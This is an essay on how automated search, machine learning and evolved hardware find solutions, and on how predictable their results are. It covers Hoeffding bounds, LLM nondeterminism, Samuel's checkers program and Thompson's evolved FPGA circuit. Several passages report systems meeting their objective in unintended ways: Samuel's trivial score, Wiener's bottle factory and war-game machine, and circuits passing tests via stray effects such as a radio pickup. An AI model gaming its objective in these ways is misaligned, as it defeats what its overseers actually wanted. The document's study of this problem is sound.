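# How Automated Machine Learning and Self-Improving Software Find Solutions, and How Predictable the Results Are

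## Programs that are written and programs that are found by search

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, uses software to choose, tune and combine models for a dataset, which a specialist would otherwise do by hand. Self-improving software changes its own code or settings and keeps the changes that score better on a test. Both belong to a wider family of methods in which a person states a goal and supplies data or a test, and a search procedure tries candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Machine learning as a whole, often described as getting computers to do things "without being explicitly programmed", is the largest member of that family.

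A derived solution is whatever an automated search finds, which may be a formula, a table of numbers, a circuit, or sometimes an ordinary-looking program. A written program is software whose rules a person devised and wrote down. Payroll systems are mostly written, while speech recognisers are mostly derived, with some written code around the derived part. How predictable a piece of software is depends partly on which kind it is, though less simply than people tend to assume.

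The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave this contrast its best-known names in a 2017 essay, "Software 2.0". Software 1.0 is source code that people write. Software 2.0 is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets. In a later restatement, which Willison (2025) reposted, Karpathy described Software 2.0 as specifying an objective and then searching the space of programs for a network that does well on it. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) treats Software 2.0 as the hypothesis that weights would replace hand-written logic altogether, and argues that a mixture arrived instead, in which language models write source code (Software 3.0, in this numbering), which people can still read.

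### Writing the rule

Conventional algorithm design starts from a specification, a statement of what the output must be for every permitted input. Stanford University's *Hoare Logic* (2008) defines a specification the same way, using the phrase "all possible inputs". The designer then works out a method and argues that it meets the specification.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one of the simplest examples. The specification is that both scales rise evenly with temperature, that water freezes at 0 °C and 32 °F, and that it boils at 100 °C and 212 °F. The method is F = 1.8C + 32. The argument is that the graph of one evenly rising scale against another is a straight line, only one straight line runs through two given points, and this one runs through both the freezing and boiling points. A programmer can therefore know that the rule works at 37 °C without testing it there.

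Programs with loops need a longer argument of the same type. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea of proving programs correct back to Alan Turing in 1949 and Robert Floyd in 1967. Tony Hoare introduced the notation P {Q} R in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). It means that if the condition P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes.

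Hoare's worked example divides x by y using nothing but subtraction. Set a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no bigger than r, take y away from r and add 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while q goes 0, 1, 2, 3. The proof rests on a single equation, x = r + y × q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass takes y from r and adds one more y to the product, so the equation still holds afterwards. The loop stops only when r is smaller than y, and at that point q and r are the quotient and the remainder. That covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers for which the loop stops. Hoare was careful about this last condition, because the notation gives no assurance that a program ever finishes. (With y = 0 this one runs for ever.)

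Hoare contrasted this with what programmers did in practice. They tried a program on particular cases, fixed whatever came out wrong and, once it had worked on a reasonably wide variety of cases, believed "that it will always work".

### Searching for the rule

A search replaces the specification with an objective, a number to raise or lower. It also needs a search space, the set of candidates it can produce. It then repeatedly proposes a candidate, scores it, and keeps it if it beats the best so far, until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. In *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications*, a survey of AutoML, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2018) split this loop into an optimiser that proposes candidates and an evaluator that scores them. They point out that specialists who tune a model by hand follow much the same loop, guided by experience and intuition. Evaluation usually takes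 the most computation, since scoring one candidate can mean training a whole model. A quick estimate saves time but may rank candidates wrongly. In their scheme, people still define the problem and collect the data.

Now suppose that nobody knows the conversion rule, but we have four pairs of readings from two slightly unreliable thermometers: 0 °C with 33 °F, 10 with 49, 20 with 69 and 30 with 85. The search space is all straight lines, and the objective is the sum of the squares of a line's four errors, where lower is better. Adjusting a candidate to data like this is called fitting, and fitting with this objective is called least squares. The table shows some lines that a search might try, along with a cubic curve from a larger search space.

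| Candidate | Sum of squared errors | Its answer at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| F = 2C + 30 | 36 | 230 °F |
| F = 1.8C + 30 | 20 | 210 °F |
| F = 1.8C + 32 | 4 | 212 °F |
| F = 1.76C + 32.6 | 3.2 | 208.6 °F |
| Cubic curve through all four readings | 0 | −587 °F |

The search rejects the correct rule, in the third row, because F = 1.76C + 32.6 scores slightly better. Each reading is one degree off, alternately too high and too low, and the chosen rule partly fits those errors. It is the best-fitting straight line for these readings, and a little calculus gives it directly. The search worked correctly, since its objective was to match the four readings as closely as possible. Unlike a specification, which determines whether an output is right, an objective only determines which of two candidates ranks higher.

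The fit uses correlation, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. Here the correlation is 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Nothing in the fit refers to freezing or boiling water. For many purposes that hardly matters, because the fitted line's error at C °C is 0.6 − 0.04C degrees, which keeps it within 0.6 degrees of the correct value from 0 to 30 °C. At 100 °C it is 3.4 degrees too low.

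A program generalises if it works on inputs outside the examples it was fitted to. When the search is allowed to use more complex curves, it can overfit. Here it finds the cubic, which passes through all four readings exactly, including their errors. At 40 °C the cubic gives 89 °F instead of 104 °F, and its value for boiling water is below absolute zero.

The usual protection is held-out data, examples that are kept out of the search and used only to judge its result. Suppose there were two more readings, 41 °F at 5 °C and 77 °F at 25 °C. The fitted line misses each by 0.4 degrees and the cubic misses each by a full degree, so the line now ranks above the cubic. But both of these readings also lie between 0 and 30 °C, so they don't show how far off the line is at 100 °C. This kind of gap between the inputs used to fit and test a model and the inputs it receives in use is called distribution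 shift.

zby's *The verifiability gradient* quotes Karpathy's later summary of the two kinds of software: Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, and Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. A task is verifiable if a system can start it afresh, make many attempts with little effort and get an automatic score for each. This describes well where search works, but it is a much weaker sense of "verify" than Hoare's. Matching thermometer readings meets all three conditions, yet the correct rule still came second among the straight lines.

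### What a held-out test establishes

Held-out testing does give a real guarantee, with a formula behind it. Take a model that sorts inputs into categories and gets 200 of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, an error rate of 2%. The true rate, over the whole source that the examples came from, could be somewhat higher or lower. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how much. For n independent examples, the probability that the observed rate differs from the true one by t or more is at most

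2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, that is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true error rate lies between roughly 0.6% and 3.4%.

This requires little of the model, which can be a straight line or a network with billions of weights, and nobody has to understand it. Because Hoeffding's margin assumes so little, it is wider than it could be. A standard approximation that accounts for how rare the errors are gives about plus or minus 0.3 points for the same test. More data narrows Hoeffding's margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many examples.

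The guarantee covers only the average error rate. Those 200 errors could be scattered at random, or they could be every example of one uncommon kind of input on which the model always fails, and the score would still be 2%. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source, so it doesn't hold under distribution shift. Finally, it requires choosing the model before looking at the held-out examples. If a search scores 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best one, a margin that holds for all of them at once is about 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.4.

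Hoare's programmer, who tried cases until they felt confident, was doing an informal version of this test. The arithmetic can support the claim that a program usually works on inputs like those tested, but not that it always works.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who call a system predictable may mean that it is repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output. They may mean that it is foreseeable, so a person can tell what the output will be without running the program. Or they may mean that it comes with a guarantee, a justified statement that holds for every permitted input.

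The fitted temperature line has all three properties. It always gives the same number, anyone can work it out with a pencil, and the expression 0.6 − 0.04C gives its exact error at any temperature whatever. Coming out of a search, then, does not by itself make software unpredictable. Two things help the line that a large model lacks. It is tiny, and a specification exists to compare it with. Searches are most useful precisely where nobody can write the specification. (What is the rule that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, pixel by pixel?)

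A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call roughly this the orchestration loop.

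Language models can give different answers to the same input, and much of this variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the scores. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is itself a repeatable program. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if someone fixes the generator's state, the weights, the input text, the method of picking tokens and the numerical environment, the output is a deterministic function of its inputs. An agent's results are harder to reproduce, because the web pages it reads can change between runs even if the generator's state is fixed.

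Keeping the numerical environment constant is the difficult part. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, even though randomness was turned off so that the software always took the top-scoring token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

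The cause was batching. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round after each step, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other requests are coming in, which users can't see. When He switched to code that keeps the order of addition the same for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

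Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, found the same pattern in a task where it has consequences, judging whether public documents for a blood glucose meter met a given requirement. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts to 14 commercial deployments of seven models, five times on each of two days. The wording varied on every deployment, and at least one verdict changed on twelve. For one prompt, five runs of the same model on the same day produced one "Satisfied", one "Not satisfied" and three "Cannot determine". Some of this variation is ordinary random sampling, which could not be turned off on eight of the deployments. How a model is served also matters, and Suzuki isolated this effect by running an openly available model on a single machine. With batch-proof code, all 700 outputs over two days were identical to the byte. With that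 code off and eight senders submitting requests at once, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on 5.

A fixed model can therefore be perfectly repeatable if its users accept slower output, but that doesn't make it predictable. Even after 700 identical outputs, the only way to find out what Suzuki's model will write about the next document is to run it. In He's experiment, a rounding difference within more arithmetic than anyone could follow by hand was enough to change the text. Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness either. Suzuki measured only whether the answers were the same, not whether they were correct, and a repeatable model that is wrong about a glucose meter will give the same wrong answer each time it gets the same input.

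One way to add the guarantee afterwards would be to prove properties of the finished network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading automatic verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code. The verifiers often returned incorrect results and could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time. The largest networks tested had 170,000 parameters (weights and similar numbers), compared with 235 billion in He's network. Tools that analyse a network's mathematics instead of its code may do better. They would still need a property to prove, and for a question like Suzuki's, whether a document satisfies a requirement, the nearest thing to a specification is an expert's opinion.

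### Where written programs fall short

Comparing real trained models with ideal written programs would be unfair, because written programs can have bugs even after they have been proved correct and tested. Binary search, for example, finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version in the book *Programming Pearls*, proved it correct and tested it, but it still had a bug. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) made the bug public two decades later. Joshua Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

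The faulty line finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. In a list of about a billion entries or more, the sum can exceed the largest whole number that the computer's format holds. It then wraps round to a negative value, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. Bentley's reasoning was correct for mathematical integers, and nobody expected lists that long in the 1980s. As computers grew, people began searching longer lists. This closely resembles distribution shift, except that the proof had an identifiable false assumption and changing one line repaired the program. Hoare's 1969 paper had already stated that a proof holds only on a machine whose arithmetic obeys the proof's axioms. It also set out several ways for a machine to treat numbers that grow too large.

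Forty years after that paper, Hoare (2009) wrote in *Retrospective* that it had been a basic mistake to set proof against testing, because the two support each other as evidence. Hoare also conceded that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification. A program can be proved to meet a specification that asks for the wrong thing, just as a search can find a program that meets a badly chosen objective.

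Henry Gordon Rice proved in a 1951 dissertation that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could always determine whether a program squares its input, it could also be used to determine whether any program A stops on a given input. One could build a new program that first runs A on that input and then squares whatever number the user supplies. The new program squares numbers if and only if A stops, so checking it would show whether A stops. But Turing had already shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

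Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, whether a person wrote them or a search found them. It rules out a single checker that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one for Hoare's division routine. With neural networks, the main obstacle is that there are far too many possible inputs to check, rather than Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, and it has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all.

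Engineers work around the theorem by accepting only programs that come with a proof, or programs in a restricted form that a tool can check. A search can likewise discard every candidate that fails this test, provided someone has been able to specify what the proof should establish.

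## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute over learning machines

In the 1950s, nobody could write down a rule for playing checkers (draughts in Britain) well, even though the rules of the game fit on a page. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used the game to study whether a machine could find one. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955, which appeared on American television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who programmed it.

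Samuel's program had to evaluate games still in progress because it could not follow every line of play to its end, which would have allowed perfect play. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. At three choices per nanosecond, a speed far beyond any machine IBM could build, it would take 10²¹ centuries.

### How the program chose a move

In checkers, the pieces move diagonally and capture by jumping. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backwards, and a player who cannot move loses. On its turn, the program normally looked three moves ahead, listing its own legal moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies. If a capture was under way at that depth, it searched further, up to a limit of 20 moves, because a count of pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

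It then gave each final position a score, which was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, something the program can count for both sides and subtract, such as how many squares each side can move to. Each w is a weight. A positive total favours the program.

The program must account for the opponent's replies when it chooses a move, so it can't simply aim for the highest score. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, leading to scores of +9 and −4, and two replies to move B, leading to +2 and +3. A sensible opponent would choose the −4 reply to A and the +2 reply to B, so B is the better move and the current position gets a score of +2. Minimax repeats this process from the furthest positions back to the present one, taking the lowest score where the opponent moves and the highest where the program moves. Samuel described the result as a backed-up score.

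### Learning by storing positions

Rote learning was the simpler of Samuel's two methods. The program saved the positions it met in play along with their backed-up scores. If a saved position later turned up three moves ahead in a new game, its stored score accounted for three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. The program saved that deeper score too, and could use it to deepen the scores of other positions.

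Storage alone did not make the program finish games. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps the win available, so the moves all had the same winning score and the program could not tell which led to a faster win. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly for every move it passed back through, so that sooner wins scored higher and sooner losses scored lower. The program also discarded positions it hadn't used for a while, because tape was limited.

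For these tests Samuel chose four features and their weights by hand, after checking how well various sets agreed with the moves of checkers masters in published games. The program eventually stored about 53,000 positions. It played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions to really improve its middle game.

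### Learning by adjusting weights

Samuel called the other method generalisation. The program changed its weights instead of keeping positions from earlier games. It needed a way to judge whether a weight was good, but the only measure available was the score that the weights produced. Samuel solved this by relying on look-ahead. A backed-up score takes account of what happens several moves later, so it should be more accurate than a score taken directly from the board. If the two disagree, the direct score is probably wrong.

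After each pair of moves, the program computed delta, the new backed-up score minus the old score. For every feature it kept a running correlation, between −1 and +1, that recorded how often the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. A match moved the correlation a small fraction of the way towards +1, and a mismatch moved it towards −1. The fraction was 1/16 for a new feature and fell as low as 1/256 with use. The feature with the strongest correlation got the maximum weight, and the others got smaller powers of two. In Samuel's published weights, the exponents are proportional to the correlations.

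This example of one adjustment uses invented numbers, with two features and a maximum weight of 16, or 2⁴, instead of Samuel's 2¹⁸. Neither side is ahead in pieces at any point.

| | Mobility | Centre control |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation before | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Weight before | 2⁴ = 16 | 2² = 4 |
| Feature value in the old position | +1 | −2 |
| Contribution to the score | +16 | −8 |
| Correlation after | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
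| Weight after | 2⁴ = 16 | 2³ = 8 |

The old position scores 16 − 8 = +8. Two moves later the backed-up score is −12, so delta is −20 and the position was worse than it had seemed. Mobility had contributed positively, opposite in sign to delta, so its correlation falls by 1.40/16. Centre control had contributed negatively, the same sign as delta, so its correlation rises by 0.80/16. The ratio of the new correlations is 0.8, so centre control's exponent is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which rounds to 3. With the new weights the old position would score 16 − 16 = 0, which is closer to −12.

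This procedure rewards a score that agrees with later scores, and it makes no reference to winning. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a useless score could meet this standard perfectly. A program that counted the squares on the board would get the same number every time, so delta would always be zero. To prevent this, Samuel set the most important feature, piece advantage, by hand and kept it out of the learning. This term counted two kings the same as three men and encouraged trading pieces when ahead. Samuel noted that if the term's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

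Samuel also wrote the list of 38 other features. The program used 16 at a time and swapped out any whose correlation stayed lowest for too long. It therefore found which features to use, whether each was good or bad, and how much each mattered. It could not invent new features. Samuel wanted it to, but he had no satisfactory method. Every attempt to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use had also failed.

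For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This change was deliberately crude, meant to move Alpha away from a set of weights that any small change would make worse.

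### How well it played

In the first 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor at first and improved until people who tried it called it better than average, but its weights fluctuated widely. At least 20 different features ranked first at some point, and two returned to first place with their signs reversed.

Samuel traced much of this to specific causes. When an opponent blundered, delta rose, and the program credited whatever features were positive at the time. New features reached high weights on little evidence. The program also credited positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the earlier ones that had prepared it. An earlier version had oscillated, like an electrical circuit with delayed feedback, because it compared scores from before and after a change of weights. After repairs, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six,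 and the weights stabilised. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had switched off Beta's updates during part of the second. Even with the improved method, the generalising program still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner, a standard beginner's ending, after 28 games.

The program's most famous result was its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, in a single game. Nealey won a return match the following year. One win is slight evidence of master strength, and Samuel did not claim the program had it. The abstract of his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a greatly improved program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

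### The phrase "without being explicitly programmed"

In his 1959 paper, Samuel hoped that learning from experience would "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". That is the closest the paper comes to the bolder definition textbooks often credit to it, of machine learning as the field that gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". Those last words are not in the paper, and the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls them a paraphrase. Samuel's program had 650 instructions for generalisation learning alone, all written by a person.

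The paraphrase goes back at least to a 1996 paper on circuit design by John Koza and colleagues, who labelled it a paraphrase. In *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming* (2000), Koza credited Samuel with a different slogan, "Tell the computer what to do, not how to do it". A 1962 essay by Samuel, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021), is more exact than either. It proposes an automatic test of how well the current weights perform and a mechanism for altering them to improve performance.

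### Could the programmer know what it would do?

Alan Turing had considered this question before Samuel's program existed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed building a simple machine and educating it like a child. He wrote that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

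Samuel knew more about the inside of his program than Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to know. The program regularly printed its 12 leading features and their correlations, and anyone could read them. After 42 games, the largest weight belonged to a combination of mobility and centre control, and the next largest to kings in the centre. But the list did not show why those weights were good, and it was still hard to tell which move they would produce after a search through many positions. Turing's qualification, that the teacher might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent, fits Samuel's case better. Samuel could predict that the program would tend to trade pieces when ahead because he had put that tendency in by hand.

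The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and so be both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but argued that this understanding would come too late to be useful if it took longer than the machine took to act. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before anyone realises that it should have stopped. Another is a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival.

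Wiener's main evidence was checkers programs, which could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours and used tactics that players found original. He concluded that the programs escaped "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extract in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* (Today in Science History), he wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. He was still critical in comments written for a colleague (Samuel, 1981), where he accused Wiener in his later years of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and objected to blaming computers for human failings.

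Samuel was right that every weight followed from the rules and the games played, and a person with enough paper could have recomputed them all. Samuel also chose the program's goal, including the sign of the piece-advantage term. But this doesn't mean Samuel knew what the results would be. The 1959 abstract describes the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified" at the start, and Samuel discovered the effect of opponents' blunders by running the program. Samuel's evidence supports the claim that the results were "put in" in the sense that they followed from the instructions, but not in the sense that the programmer foresaw them.

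Wiener's claim about control doesn't fit this program well. The program took about 30 seconds to make a move, its weights were open to inspection, and Samuel could stop it or restore an earlier set. Its win over Samuel shows skill at checkers and has little to do with escaping anyone's control. Wiener's warning about purposes fits much better. Samuel attacked the idea that a machine could have a will, and Wiener had invited that attack by comparing machines to clever slaves, but the warning doesn't depend on that idea. The bottle factory and the score that counts squares both do well by the measure they were given and are useless for what their owners wanted. Samuel saw the danger in time because the program was small and he understood checkers.

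### Solving checkers

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in "Checkers Is Solved" that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Unlike Samuel's program, theirs is guaranteed never to lose from the starting position, whatever the opponent does.

The team started with positions where the game is over and worked backwards one move at a time, finding earlier positions whose results were now certain. This gave them databases with the exact result (win, loss or draw) for all 39 trillion or so positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening until each line that mattered reached a database position or a result they could otherwise prove.

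Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, far fewer than Samuel's 10⁴⁰ choices of move, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The forward search needed only around 10¹⁴ of these positions. To prove that one side can avoid losing, a search must cover every move by the opponent, but only one good reply to each. Doing this for both sides proves that the game is a draw. The work had begun in 1989 and at times used 200 computers.

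The proof does not make the program's moves predictable to a person, since nobody can memorize 39 trillion results. It also leaves many positions unsolved, because perfect play never needs to reach them. But for positions in the databases, including those with two kings against one, the program uses exact results instead of the weighted sum.

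## A circuit designed by artificial evolution

Samuel's program could reweight the features on his list but could not add new ones. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, gave a search much more freedom. It could change every switch in one corner of a chip, guided only by a measurement of what the chip then did. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the result, a very small circuit that could tell two tones apart. It took months of further work to explain most of how the circuit did this, and part of it is still unexplained.

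### The chip and the task

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuit a user can change after manufacture by loading a new string of bits into its memory. Thompson's had 64 × 64 cells, each connected to its four neighbours. The bits determine which neighbours a cell takes its inputs from, which simple logical function it computes (such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1"), and what it sends out in each direction. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, with one input and one output. No string of bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

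The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second (1 kHz or 10 kHz). The circuit was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

An engineer would normally use a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate. With a clock that ticks a million times a second, the circuit would count about 500 ticks each time the slow tone goes high and about 50 for the fast one, so any threshold in between separates them. A resistor and capacitor outside the chip could also do the timing, but Thompson supplied neither a clock nor these parts. One cycle of the slow tone lasts a millisecond, while each cell reacts in under five billionths of a second, and many people thought that 100 such cells could not do the job alone.

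A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and its output needs a moment to settle at high or low. A clock's second purpose is to make the rest of the circuit wait until the output has settled. As Gordon and Bentley explain in *Evolving Hardware*, a review of the field, the manufacturer can then guarantee that the chip will behave like ideal logic over a stated range of conditions. Engineers rely on this guarantee when they reason in 0s and 1s and when they move a design from one chip to another, much as Hoare's proofs rely on the axioms of arithmetic. Thompson's search didn't have to follow the design rules that the guarantee depends on.

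### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by recombining and altering those that score well. Thompson's candidates were strings of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible candidates. The search started with 50 random strings.

To score a string, a desktop computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score (called fitness) was

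|k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ is the total reading for the 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz bursts. A bigger difference between the two average outputs gave a higher score. The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so either tone could produce the high output.

The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a small bias in the measurement. A circuit that copied its input to its output got a reading about 0.7% higher for the slow tone, and without the correction the search got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson had also tried checking only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1. Those attempts failed, which he took as a sign that the score has to reflect very small improvements.

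The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents that the program drew at random, with better odds for higher ranks, so that the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. With probability 0.7, the program made an offspring by crossover, joining the start of one parent to the end of another. For example, with eight bits instead of 1,800, the parents 11010010 and 01101011, cut after the third bit, give 11001011. Mutation then flipped bits at random, at a rate Thompson set to average 2.7 flips per string. Flipping the sixth bit of the example offspring would give 11001111.

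Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The table shows how the best circuit behaved along the way.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | Constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz, with odd waveforms |
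| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the two outputs swapped, which the score allowed. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay that Thompson could see on an oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time. He also tried frequencies outside the test. The output stayed at 0 volts for every frequency he tried below 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts for those above 4.5 kHz. For frequencies in between, it flickered between the two voltages.

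### Taking the circuit apart

Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half the wiring and cells. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped it (forced its output to a constant 0 or 1), and kept the clamp if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for the program to detect, so he checked those by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. He found that 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance.

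A few of these cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping most of them caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during the run, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. He heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature.

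Moving the circuit reduced its performance less than many retellings suggest. When Thompson loaded the final population onto another part of the same chip, the previous best circuit scored about 7% lower. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same model.

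Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months studying the circuit and, according to Gordon and Bentley, called the way it worked "bizarre". The output changes only when the input falls from high to low. While the input is high, all the logic settles almost at once and then does nothing. Within 200 billionths of a second after the input falls, the output correctly reflects how long the input was high. Some physical effect must therefore store the length of the pulse while the logic is inactive. Thompson and Layzell ruled out signals circulating in the wiring and heat from the circuit. Their best guess was a tiny unintended store of electric charge that slowly filled or drained. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

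They understood the later steps better. The stored effect changes how one part of the circuit begins to oscillate when the input falls, and the other parts turn that difference into a steady output. This process depends on precise signal delays. The apparently unconnected cells lie on or beside the wires that carry those signals, and probably fine-tune the delays.

Circuits with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a five-second test would miss that. Even a partial explanation of this circuit let Thompson and Layzell conclude that such a fault was very unlikely, because the circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high.

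### What the test held constant

The search had no information about capacitance or temperature. It only kept strings that scored well on one patch of silicon in one laboratory. If a stray electrical effect was present in every test, a string's circuit could depend on it as safely as on a proper component, without being penalized in the score. Running such a circuit in a warmer room or on a different chip is a distribution shift.

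Other experiments found the same dependence. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, described evolved oscillators (circuits that produce a regular signal) whose frequency varied with the temperature and the individual piece of silicon. They also ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the test could not distinguish from the target itself. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also tried to evolve an oscillator. As Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) recounts, one of their circuits acted as a radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating. It passed the test because the computer was always there.

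Newer chips have not removed the problem. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. They had also designed a simple oscillator by hand, again without a clock. It ran on all four chips tested, though its frequency varied by about 6%. Leaving out the clock therefore makes any design somewhat sensitive to the chip, but the evolved design was far more sensitive.

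### Evolving under varied conditions

Thompson's solution was to vary those conditions. The 1997 paper proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) describes a smaller version that he built, called the Evolvatron. It used five chips, kept at the limits of the conditions the circuit was supposed to tolerate. He evolved the final population of the tone experiment further on these chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, some robustness evolved in four cases out of five.

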